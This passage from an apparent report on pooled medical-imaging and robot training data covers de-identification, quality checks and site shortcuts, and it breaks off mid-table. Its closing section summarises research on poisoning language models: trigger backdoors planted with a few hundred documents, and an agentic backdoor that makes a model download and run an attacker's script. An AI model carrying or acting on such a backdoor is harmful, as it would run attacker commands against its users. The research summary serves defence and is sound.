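MIDRC therefore uses several checks in sequence, which Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024) outline in the second part of the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. The hospital first runs RSNA's anonymising software on its own computers and uploads the result to a central site, where a second program cleans the headers again. A person then reviews the images with a viewer that condenses a whole series of scan slices into a few pictures. Finally, an AI tool searches the pictures for text before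 the images move to MIDRC's repository. In one chest X-ray, the AI tool found a date and time so faint that a person could easily have missed them.

How much a series of checks helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose one study in 100 still contains an identifier when it leaves the hospital, and each of three later checks misses a tenth of these. If the checks fail independently, the share that slips through is

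0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or about two of the 190,000 studies MIDRC had released by February 2025. If all three checks miss the same cases, about 190 slip through. A steward therefore gains more from a different type of check, such as text detection, than from repeating the same one.

Scans of the head are harder to de-identify because software can reconstruct the face from them. In one experiment presented at the workshop, researchers photographed 84 people who had had MRI scans and used commercial face recognition to match the photographs to the scans. The correct scan was the top match for 83% of them, and newer versions of the software reached 98% on some types of scan. Replacing each face with an average one cut the rate to 8%, which is still above chance. Matching was easier than in many real attacks because the person in the photograph was always among the people scanned. "De-facing"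 cannot be used on scans of many head and neck cancers because it would remove the tumour. Clunie and colleagues report that collections of these scans may need restricted access and data use agreements instead.

MAGIC removes faces from patient images in Zurich. This and the scrambling of other data cost about 1,800 Swiss francs per 300 patients. The team shifts the date of each stroke by up to three weeks and alters numerical values by up to 5%, but leaves the outcomes unchanged. It keeps no key linking the new patient codes to the old ones, so, as Baazaoui and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can go back to a patient's file for more information after the transfer. A researcher who notices an implausible blood test therefore cannot find out whether it was a typing error.

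### Quarantine, quality checks and feedback

MIDRC adds new studies to its public collection only after they pass its quality checks. In February 2025, two thirds of all the studies it had received were still in the backlog, which suggests that checking is much slower than collecting. Sound studies have to wait too, so this share is not an error rate.

INCISIVE, a 42-month project funded by the European Union, provides error figures. It built a repository of images and clinical records for breast, lung, colorectal and prostate cancer, stored on servers at the hospitals that supplied them. Tsave, Kosvyra and colleagues scored the clinical data on four main measures in *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* (2025). The ranges below run from the worst to the best combination of cancer type and study phase.

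| Measure | What it tests | Example of a failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether all mandatory information is present, including scans from diagnosis and a later date | No follow-up scan | 36% to 68% |
| Validity | Whether values have the agreed format and range | Cancer stage entered as "3" instead of "III" | 62% to 75% |
| Consistency | Whether related entries agree | Biopsy findings for a patient marked "No Biopsy" | 59% to 85% |
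| Integrity | Whether the images match the clinical record | Three scans supplied, four declared | 91% to 100% |

The scores may understate how complete the data are. Tsave and colleagues describe the completeness measure in one place as the share of patients with a complete record and in another as the share of fields filled in. Under the first definition, a single missing item makes a patient's record count as incomplete. Some patients also had not yet had a follow-up visit, and the rules did not always allow for differences in how hospitals work.

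Consistency scores were as low as 59% for records that hospitals had made before the project, but between 79% and 85% for records collected during it. Tsave and colleagues suggest that the newer records benefited from predefined templates and clearer instructions. They also say a likely reason for the low scores is that the tool hospitals could use to check their own data did not test for consistency, but that doesn't explain why the newer records scored higher. If the templates and instructions made the difference, telling people what to enter beforehand worked better than looking for mistakes afterwards.

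The team also looked at the balance of patients and found, for example, that one lung cancer dataset had 19 men and one woman. Searching for duplicate images was less successful. Each DICOM file carries a number that should be unique, but de-identification had changed some of these numbers, so most of the apparent duplicates were different images. Software that compared the pictures also raised false alarms, including one for a CT series that it scored as 92% similar, so people still had to check the images.

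INCISIVE gave hospitals a tool to check formats, completeness and de-identification before uploading data, but did not require them to use it. A later inspection found 2,000 images that still recorded the patient's sex and 2,098 that recorded the age, although the protocol required the removal of both. Some hospitals had also encoded dates with the wrong patient number, which made it harder to tell a diagnostic scan from a follow-up. None of this identified anyone, and the clinical records contained the correct dates. The team told the hospitals so they could fix the problems before developers used the data.

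Tsave and colleagues concluded that such checks should be mandatory. Their figures do not show how many of the errors came from hospitals that skipped the tool, which would require a comparison with hospitals that ran it. The recommendation is still sound, because the check is automatic and requires little of a hospital, and a field that someone forgets to remove could contain a patient's name.

Often the only way to fix an error is to tell the hospital that contributed the record, because it has the original. INCISIVE's older breast and colorectal records had relatively high validity scores because the people who collected them had made corrections after a first measurement. In the Human Tumor Atlas Network, a US cancer project, centres de-identify their own files. The coordinating team then extracts the header data, uses software to rank the values by how likely they are to contain something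 like a name, and sends suspicious ones back to the centre. Even a harmless-looking entry, such as the number of days between a reference date and the preparation of a tissue sample, can help someone work out a patient's date of birth.

### The images MIDRC holds back

MIDRC withholds a fifth of its images for testing and uses a sampling program to balance the demographics of the withheld and public images. According to Kinahan, a developer requests a test by submitting a finished algorithm and specifying the clinical task and the group of patients it is intended for. MIDRC advises on the test, draws a suitable sample and runs the algorithm in a closed computing environment. The developer receives the results and can include them in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

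Kinahan gives an AUC of 0.82 as an example of a result. AUC is a standard measure of how well an algorithm separates two groups. An algorithm with an AUC of 0.82 scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 82% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The algorithm has to be finished before it is tested on the withheld images, because a developer who could submit one version after another would gradually adapt it to them. Withholding images does not catch errors that affect the whole pool, since the public and withheld images come from the same hospitals and go through the same checks. If a hospital habitually mislabels a condition, the mistake appears in both sets, and an algorithm that has learned the mistake will score better for it.

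### Robot data with a shared protocol

Robotics laboratories can standardise their data far more than hospitals can, because they produce it specifically for training. For DROID, 50 people at 13 institutions pooled recordings they made over 12 months. Every site used the same model of robot arm, gripper, cameras and hand-held controllers, mounted on a desk with wheels (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, *DROID*, 2024).

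The protocol was also the same everywhere. The collector wheeled the robot to a new scene, positioned and calibrated the cameras, and entered all the tasks that the scene allowed. For each recording, the software chose one of these tasks at random so that collectors would not keep repeating the easy ones. It also prompted them from time to time to move a camera, change the lighting or add an object. The collector marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The release contains about 76,000 successes and 16,000 failures, and each recording includes the collector's ID and the name of the building.

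The recorded building names and serial numbers made it much easier for the DROID team to correct errors in scene numbering. The software issued a new scene number whenever someone reported moving the robot or the outer cameras, but people mislabelled some changes and sometimes returned to an earlier scene. DROID ended up with 2,080 scene numbers. The team grouped them by robot, laboratory and building, sorted them by time, and found only 564 distinct scenes.

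### Robot data from anyone

Anyone with a robot can upload recordings to Hugging Face, and many people do, often using cheap arms such as the SO-100. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small robot-control model trained entirely on such contributions. The researchers selected 481 datasets, containing about 22,900 recordings, by type of robot, number of recordings, overall quality and coverage.

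The task labels were poor. Some datasets had a placeholder such as "task desc" instead of an instruction, some had only "Hold" or "Up", and some had nothing. Shukor and colleagues had an AI model that can interpret images write a short description of the task from sample frames and the original label. Camera names were just as unreliable. A camera called "laptop" might show the view from above, from the side or from the robot's wrist, so the team renamed the cameras by hand.

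A year later, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners used a stricter filter for a larger model. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, describe four stages:

1. Software checks that a dataset has the required fields and that the recorded actions and robot positions are valid and uncorrupted.
2. The team removes datasets that people made to evaluate a model.
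3. It drops datasets whose licence or codebase makes them ineligible.
4. It scores three sampled recordings from each remaining dataset with TOPReward, an automated measure of quality, and keeps the dataset if their average is high enough.

If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three scores, a dataset stays when

(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 3 > τ

where τ is the average score of a group of datasets that people had audited and found to be good. This last stage removed 438 of 1,660 datasets and left 1,222, from 377 users.

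The third stage depends on licence labels, which are often wrong on hosting sites. The fourth examines very little of each dataset. The datasets that passed have 31 recordings on average. If five of the 31 were bad, a random sample of three would miss all five 58% of the time.

The threshold is also puzzling. In most groups, about half the members score below the average, so this rule would probably have rejected many of the audited datasets, yet 74% of the community's datasets passed. Either the typical contribution was as good as the audited datasets, or the score doesn't measure some of what the auditors valued.

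Fang and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the instructions, and the share of unique ones in the community data rose from 1.5% to 34%. This share measures variety, not accuracy. Because the prompt asked for descriptions of randomly chosen lengths, even identical tasks would get different wording.

The finished model shows that open contributions can be useful. It averaged 56.7%, with partial credit, on five tasks with an SO-100 arm, compared with 2.3% for SmolVLA. The two models differ in size, design and other training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

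### What strict admission and openness cost

Strict admission rules narrow the range of centres and cases that a dataset covers. Five of MAGIC's seven founding centres are in Switzerland, and Baazaoui and colleagues warn that Swiss treatment standards may influence the outcomes in the data. They also note that accepting only complete cases could introduce bias.

An experiment with DROID suggests that more data from the same places would not make up for this. Khazatsky and colleagues trained robots on 7,362 recordings from 20 scenes, and on the same number drawn at random from the whole pool. Robots trained on the more varied data did better under unfamiliar conditions.

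The requirements can also exclude whole groups of institutions. N3C, the US pool of COVID-19 health records that researchers have tried to link to MIDRC, requires a health system to have a research data warehouse, several legal agreements and staff who can send updates as often as every week. *Building a collaborative ecosystem across the IDeA-CTR networks* (Anzalone, Patrick and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard joining was for research centres in states that have historically received little federal research funding. Many of these centres serve rural and poor communities, which the pandemic hit especially hard, so a pool without them would have been least informative about the patients at greatest risk.

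N3C kept its usual requirements for these sites. To help the sites meet them, the centres shared project coordinators, contract templates and data analysts, and N3C sent each site report cards on its data. At the busiest time, the equivalent of 1.6 full-time coordinators supported all the sites. The group grew from eight sites in 2020 to 14 in 2023. When Anzalone and colleagues surveyed the sites, ten of the 11 that answered said they were likely to join research networks in future. The survey could not include institutions that never managed to join, but help on this scale is a small burden compared with the harm of leaving entire regions out.

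An open pool brings in more people and places, but it leaves checking and correcting the data to developers, who may each have to repeat the work. The SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 teams both rewrote task labels from the same community of users. Fang and colleagues released their filtered and relabelled version, so the next team can start from that. In a strict pool, the contributor and the steward do this work once for everyone.

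It is harder to say how much better a strict pool's data are. Robots trained partly on DROID succeeded more often than those using the next best option, by 22 percentage points under familiar conditions and 17 under unfamiliar ones. The alternatives included Open X-Embodiment, which accepts data from whatever equipment a laboratory has. But all the tests used DROID's own robot setup, which favoured its data. Fang and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of DROID's recordings had idle stretches, failed attempts or repetitive instructions, though they could still use 74,604 after filtering.

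How strict the checks should be depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A steward can't take back a patient's name once it is published, so strict rules on legal authority and de-identification are justified even if some hospitals stay out. A missing field or a vague task label is easier to repair, and a pool that rejects contributors over such faults loses more than it gains. An open pool can still require some checks. A hosting site could refuse any upload whose task label is "task desc", and the contributor, who knows what the robot was doing, could correct it in seconds.

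### What no intake check can establish

A valid value can still be wrong. INCISIVE's rules accept "III" as a cancer stage whether or not the patient's cancer is at stage III. To find such an error, someone would have to consult the patient's file or ask another doctor to review the case, and in a pool like MAGIC, no one can consult the file once the data are transferred.

The steward also can't see what a contributor left out. MAGIC relies on each centre to search its own registry for missing patients. The steward must likewise trust that whoever signed had the legal authority to do so.

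Checks also cannot prove that data are anonymous. AI models can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, though radiologists do no better than chance, and nobody knows exactly how the models do it. Experts at the workshop agreed that there is still no absolute test for a de-identification process, only comparisons of performance. One such comparison uses an answer key and nearly 173,000 images into which TCIA's curators inserted invented names, dates and other identifiers. A tool that finds them all may still miss identifiers in places its testers didn't think of.

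A saboteur can make harmful data look ordinary enough to pass intake checks. Honest contributors can also introduce problems that these checks miss, because most examine one contribution at a time. For example, two hospitals can each send complete, correctly labelled X-rays that differ in some way neither would notice, and a model trained on both may learn that difference instead of the disease.

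## What goes wrong when honest contributors' data are combined?

A model trained on data from several sites can learn to recognise the site instead of doing the task. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients than another and also produces darker X-rays. Every image and diagnosis is correct, but darker images in the pooled data show disease more often, so the model may learn to predict disease from darkness. This kind of irrelevant cue is called a shortcut, and it stops working at a third hospital where darkness is unrelated to disease.

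A little algebra shows when this can happen. Take two sites that contribute equally, and assume that within each site the outcome u (such as disease) is unrelated to the surroundings v (such as a dark image). In the pool,

p(u, v) − p(u)p(v) = ¼ × [p₁(u) − p₂(u)] × [p₁(v) − p₂(v)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions at the two sites. The left side is zero when u and v are unrelated. If 50% of the first hospital's patients are ill and 90% of its images are dark, against 10% and 10% at the second, the right side is 0.08. Dark images of ill patients then make up 23% of the pool instead of the 15% expected by chance. If the hospitals matched on either illness or darkness, the false association would disappear.

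### X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of Mount Sinai's images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers trained a model on Mount Sinai and NIH images and tested it on new patients.

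| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model scored higher on the two hospitals' images combined than on either hospital's alone, because it could raise its score on the combined test by telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another model that Zech and colleagues trained correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

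To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's patients. When Mount Sinai's rate was 9.9% and NIH's was 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' patients and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's.

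Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough. The original pooled model also did no worse there than models trained on one hospital's data, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The clearest harm from pooling was therefore that the test result greatly overstated how well the model could be expected to perform at a new hospital.

Data can differ even between departments of the same hospital. The model could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's every time. The two sets of X-rays came from different manufacturers' scanners, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

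### Pathology slides and COVID-19 scans

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a US collection of more than 20,000 digital images of tumour slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examined slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Their models identified which hospital had sent each slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. Models given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so the slide-based models relied mostly on differences in how hospitals prepared, stained and scanned the tissue.

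Howard and colleagues then measured how much this inflates test results. They split the slides into three groups, trained models on two and tested them on the third. In the ordinary test, slides from one hospital could appear in both training and testing. The stricter test kept each hospital's slides together in one group. Of 56 features that models could predict in the ordinary test, 51 scored lower in the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting breast cancer patients' genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is little better than guessing. Features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, changed little.

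*Biased data, biased AI* reports a similar result for 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. A network trained on everyday objects picked up enough detail in the slides to identify the institution with 70% accuracy. A network of the same design, trained to classify cancers on TCGA, reached more than 86% without being trained to recognise institutions. Some of this increase may be legitimate if institutions sent slides of different types of cancer.

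During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers hurriedly combined public datasets. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, notes that most of the published papers it discusses took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a Guangzhou collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues (2020), warned that a model trained on X-rays of young children with pneumonia and adults with COVID-19 may simply learn to tell children from adults.

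Roberts and colleagues also warned about hidden duplicates in "Frankenstein" datasets like those Kinahan described, which people redistribute under a new name. A developer who downloads both the original and the new version gets many images twice. If the developer randomly assigns 80% of the pool to training, a test image with one other copy in the pool has an 80% chance of having that copy in the training data. With two other copies, the chance that at least one is in the training data is 96%. This can happen without any contributor making a mistake, since each dataset may be free of duplicates on its own.

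### Robots that ignore the instruction

Robotics laboratories differ in both tasks and surroundings, so the same problem is likely when they pool data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for it in 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment. They used existing image models to turn the first picture of each recording into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar numbers. They then calculated

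diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × d²)

over pairs of pictures in a sub-dataset, where d is the distance between two pictures' numbers and t sets how close they must be to count as similar. If all the pictures are identical, diversity is 1, and it grows as they become more varied. Disparity uses the same formula for pairs from different sub-datasets.

Every sub-dataset was much less diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Pictures from different laboratories were broadly alike, since most show an indoor tabletop, but they seldom matched closely. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks, as worded in the instructions, appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

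Xing and colleagues then told three models trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a separate sub-dataset collected with Google's robots.

*APT* (2026) gives a short proof of why training allows a model to ignore instructions. If the scene leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, the best model that ignores instructions has a loss at most ε higher than the best model that uses them. When each laboratory records a single task in its own room, ε is zero, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss without using the instruction.

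### A formula for two sites with nothing in common

Xing and colleagues measured the false association with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other:

normalised mutual information = 2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

The relevant factor, such as the position of an object, is u, and the irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint, is v. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about a factor in bits. A factor with two equally likely values has one bit of entropy, and a factor with four has two bits. I is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other.

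If two sites share no viewpoints, the viewpoint identifies the site, which is worth exactly one bit, so I = 1. The entropy of each factor in the pool is the average of its entropies at the two sites, plus one bit for the choice of site. If C is the sum of all four entropies within the sites, H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

Suppose each site has four equally likely object positions and two equally likely viewpoints. Then C = 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the result is 0.4. With one position and one viewpoint per site, C = 0 and the result is 1. Variety within a site makes the shared bit less useful but doesn't remove it. With four positions per site, the viewpoint narrows eight possible positions to four, so the model still has to look for the object. With one position per site, the viewpoint alone determines where the object is.

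The formula assumes that the sites share no positions or viewpoints, that they contribute equally, and that position and viewpoint are unrelated within each site. Adding sites of the same kind makes the problem worse. For 60 sites, each with four positions and two viewpoints of its own, the same derivation gives about 0.80.

Xing and colleagues also derived an upper limit for sites that overlap, which falls to zero when the sites share all their values. The true result can exceed this limit when sites use the same values in different proportions. If one site uses the first of two positions and the first of two viewpoints 90% of the time each, and the other site uses them 10% of the time each, the true result is 0.32, but the limit is zero. The hospitals studied by Zech and colleagues also differed in this way, as both had patients with and without pneumonia, but in very different proportions.

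### Testing the shortcut directly

Xing and colleagues used a simulator to test whether three models actually use an association that exists in their training data. A robot arm had to move a bowl to a plate, and the instruction described where the bowl was. Each of the two sub-datasets paired its own range of camera angles with its own set of bowl positions, and the test swapped these pairings. Widening the range of angles within the sub-datasets, or narrowing the gap between the two ranges, made all three models less likely to rely on the camera angle instead of the instruction.

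More variety did not always help. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero, because the change had in effect split the data among ten small sites.

The team also trained π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on a real robot arm with two cameras. Each camera recorded only one of two tasks, 20 times. In the swapped test, π0 succeeded 20% of the time. After the team added recordings of a third object from both cameras, it succeeded 75% of the time and no longer chose the task based on the camera. The test had only ten trials per condition. The new recordings also made the dataset larger, but that alone would not explain why the shortcut disappeared.

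These experiments were small, with at most ten tasks in the simulator and three on the real arm. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which cues models rely on when trained on all of Open X-Embodiment.

Newer models still take shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulator test with a large difference in viewpoint. π0 followed the camera instead of the instruction in 99% of swapped trials, and its successor π0.5 did so in all of them. Xing and colleagues had praised π0.5 because its developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and controlled their own data carefully. Those precautions did not prevent the shortcut once π0.5 was fine-tuned on two badly matched sub-datasets.

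SmolVLA, the small model trained on community recordings, never followed the camera, but it completed the right task in only 10% of the swapped trials. On a real robot, where the cup's colour and a background towel both matched the task, it followed those cues 27.5% of the time. A version of SmolVLA with an older image-and-language component followed them every time. Shortcuts therefore depend on the developer's choice of model as well as the data. General benchmark scores are a poor guide to that choice, because the component with the best scores produced a robot model that often took the shortcut.

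Ordinary success rates don't reveal any of this. *PerturBot* (2026) explains that when the cue and the real evidence agree, a model can succeed by relying on either one.

### Remedies and how they fail

The most direct remedy is to make the laboratories' data overlap. A steward could ask every laboratory to record a few common tasks, as Xing and colleagues did with their third object. This costs money and requires cooperation before collection starts, and it works poorly if the laboratories record the common tasks in very different proportions. DROID's makers instead gave every laboratory the same equipment, which removes some differences in surroundings but not those in rooms and lighting.

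Harmonisation is meant to remove the differences afterwards. In pathology, software can adjust the colours of slides to a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, but models could still identify the hospital with an average AUC above 0.85 because differences in texture remained. Stronger processing could also erase signs of the disease. In robotics, Xing and colleagues used software to generate the view from the missing camera, which raised π0's success in the swapped test from 20% to 55%. Real recordings of a third object achieved a higher rate. They had not tried generating views for a pool as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the cost and the errors in generated images could be serious.

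A developer can also reweight the pool so that some sub-datasets count for more in training. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a simple version that takes at most 1,200 recordings from each Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset because many are highly repetitive. Reweighting can matter a great deal for safety. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) called the weights "critical and fragile". When they combined a few recordings of their own tasks with Open X-Embodiment, they found that robots trained by the standard method without weights were too dangerous to run.

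Weighting whole sub-datasets can't remove a shortcut between sites that have nothing in common. If one site counts for 90% of training and the other for 10%, the viewpoint still identifies the site every time. Weighting helps when sites share tasks or diagnoses and the developer can balance them within each site, as Zech and colleagues did when they equalised the pneumonia rates.

Choosing individual recordings is more precise. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) reports that pooling data from five robot sources lowered average success on real robots by 10.8 percentage points, and that weighting individual samples reduced the loss to 3.3 points. The paper attributes the loss to conflicts between robot bodies, so the result doesn't show that the method removes shortcuts. Automatic selection can also strengthen a shortcut. *Deployment-Time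 Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a task in which a robot may respond to a white background instead of a stack of books. A program that learns to separate successful attempts from failed ones may rely on the same background and then select recordings that reinforce the mistake.

Wei and colleagues offer an alternative for robot models that generate movements by refining random noise in steps. The early steps settle the overall plan and the late steps the fine motion. Their method uses each pooled recording only for the steps where it resembles the target data. On a table-cleaning task with 50 recordings of its own, adding Open X-Embodiment data improved standard training by only 2 to 3%, and increasing the number of sub-datasets from 27 to 48 brought no further gain. The new method did 12% better than standard training and continued to improve with more sub-datasets.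 It does not yet handle differences in camera images, which cause most of the shortcuts described here.

Gerigk and colleagues changed the training instead of the data. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small program that predicts the task from the image alone, and trains the image-processing part of the model to make that prediction harder. The instruction then becomes the more reliable guide to the task. π0 stopped following the camera entirely, and its success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%. With π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The team also used swapped trials to tune the method, so a developer needs some crossed data to apply it the same way.

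Testing on a left-out site does not remove a shortcut, but it can expose one. The developer trains on all sites but one and tests on the one left out. MIDRC's withheld images can't do this job, since they come from the same hospitals as the public ones. Left-out-site tests have weaknesses of their own:

- A small site gives an uncertain answer, as Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases did.
- With few sites, the groups can be badly unbalanced. In Howard and colleagues' colorectal cancer data, one group held more than three quarters of the patients whose status for one tumour marker was known.
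- The test can reject a true association that happens to exist at only one site.
- It misses shortcuts that work everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a collapsed lung by looking for the chest tube doctors use to treat it. Such a model could pass at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.
- If the left-out site is a Frankenstein dataset under a new name, it may contain the training images.

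Even so, I would expect every developer to run this check first, because it doesn't require a hypothesis about which cue the model is using.

### Who answers for a shortcut?

Thompson's questions about what each party contributed, knew and could do help assign responsibility. A hospital that sent accurate X-rays could not have known how its pneumonia rate compared with every other contributor's, but the steward could have. A table of diagnoses by hospital would have shown Mount Sinai's 34.2% beside NIH's 1.2% before anyone trained a model, and Howard and colleagues recommend reporting such differences. A steward should therefore have to answer for failing to publish that table, and for removing the site labels that developers need to test a model on a site left out of training. The developer should have to answer for its choice of model, weights and test.

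Trying to trace the harm to one contributor is unlikely to identify its cause. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each robot recording helps a model, without retraining it, by comparing the change the recording would make to the model's weights with the change a few trusted recordings would make. This method is good at finding failed attempts. But when a model learns a shortcut from the difference between two hospitals' data, removing either hospital's data would remove the shortcut, so a high or low score for one hospital's images would not make that hospital responsible.

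Responsibility changes once someone has discovered a problem in a dataset, because the steward is best placed to keep others from repeating the error. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona et al., 2025) found that evidence of shortcuts and wrong labels in medical datasets often never reaches the original documentation. CheXpert, a widely used chest X-ray dataset, came out without a datasheet. Some of its creators later helped write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it. A developer who downloads such a dataset may repeat an error that other researchers have already explained in print.

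## How much harm can one malicious contributor do?

The faults described so far are accidental, but a malicious contributor can cause them on purpose through data poisoning, which means planting training data to change a model's behaviour. Suppose this attacker controls only a small part of the pool, and not the other contributors' data, the training software or the finished model. The attacker often aims to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters, is present. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor usually passes them.

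A few hundred documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models trained on as many as 260 billion tokens. Planting a backdoor that makes a model run an attacker's commands took far more documents.

### Does the number or the share of bad records matter?

A pool becomes safer as it grows if the harm depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, because the attacker has to supply more poison to keep up with the honest contributions. Growth offers no protection if only the number of poisoned examples matters. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%.

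Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text.

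The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this more than twentyfold difference had little effect on the outcome. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

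One plausible reason is that, if the trigger appears nowhere else in the pool, no clean example reverses the poison's effect on the weights. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

Adding clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning backdoor that makes a model answer someone called Michael in German. With 3,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 30,000, Gemma-3-4b-it reached a German response rate of 42.7%, averaged over three runs. With 2,500 in a dataset of 100,000, it reached 92.0% in a single run. Dilution did work when there were few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, another model, Qwen3-8B, stopped answering in German when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. But with 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even as clean data increased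 to 400,000 examples. Extra clean data seems to give little protection once the number of poisoned examples passes some minimum.

The share does matter for a different kind of harm, a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the pretraining text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted

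Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If an attacker's contribution stays the same while the pool grows tenfold, ε falls to a tenth and the damage falls by a factor of 10ᵃ. Halder and colleagues proved that a should normally be 2 if the loss changes smoothly with ε. The poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its lowest point, a small shift raises it only in proportion to ε². In their experiments a was not a whole number, which they explain by the outsized influence of rare examples. Either way, a growing pool dilutes this damage, which it does not reliably do to a backdoor.

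### A backdoor that runs commands

Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous planted behaviour, downloading and running a script under the attacker's control. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that issues commands on a computer. This later training had three stages: examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, and practice on tasks that software can grade. An attack on a prompt counted as successful if the agent issued the command to download and run the script at least once in 32 tries.

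One trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the intended victim's computer. It worked on 92.7% of prompts with the 4-billion model, 51.9% with the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% with the smallest. The 4-billion model issued the command on 50.9% of individual tries. The other trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, and it worked on 10.5% of prompts with the 4-billion model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

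The attack worked much less well on the 4-billion-parameter model when less of the data was poisoned. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did not follow this pattern with the rare string. The attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in a single run at 0.025% poison, but on only 4.0% on average at 0.1%. The first two rows below are averages of three training runs, and the rest are single runs.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Model size | Trigger | Prompts on which the attack worked |
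|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% |
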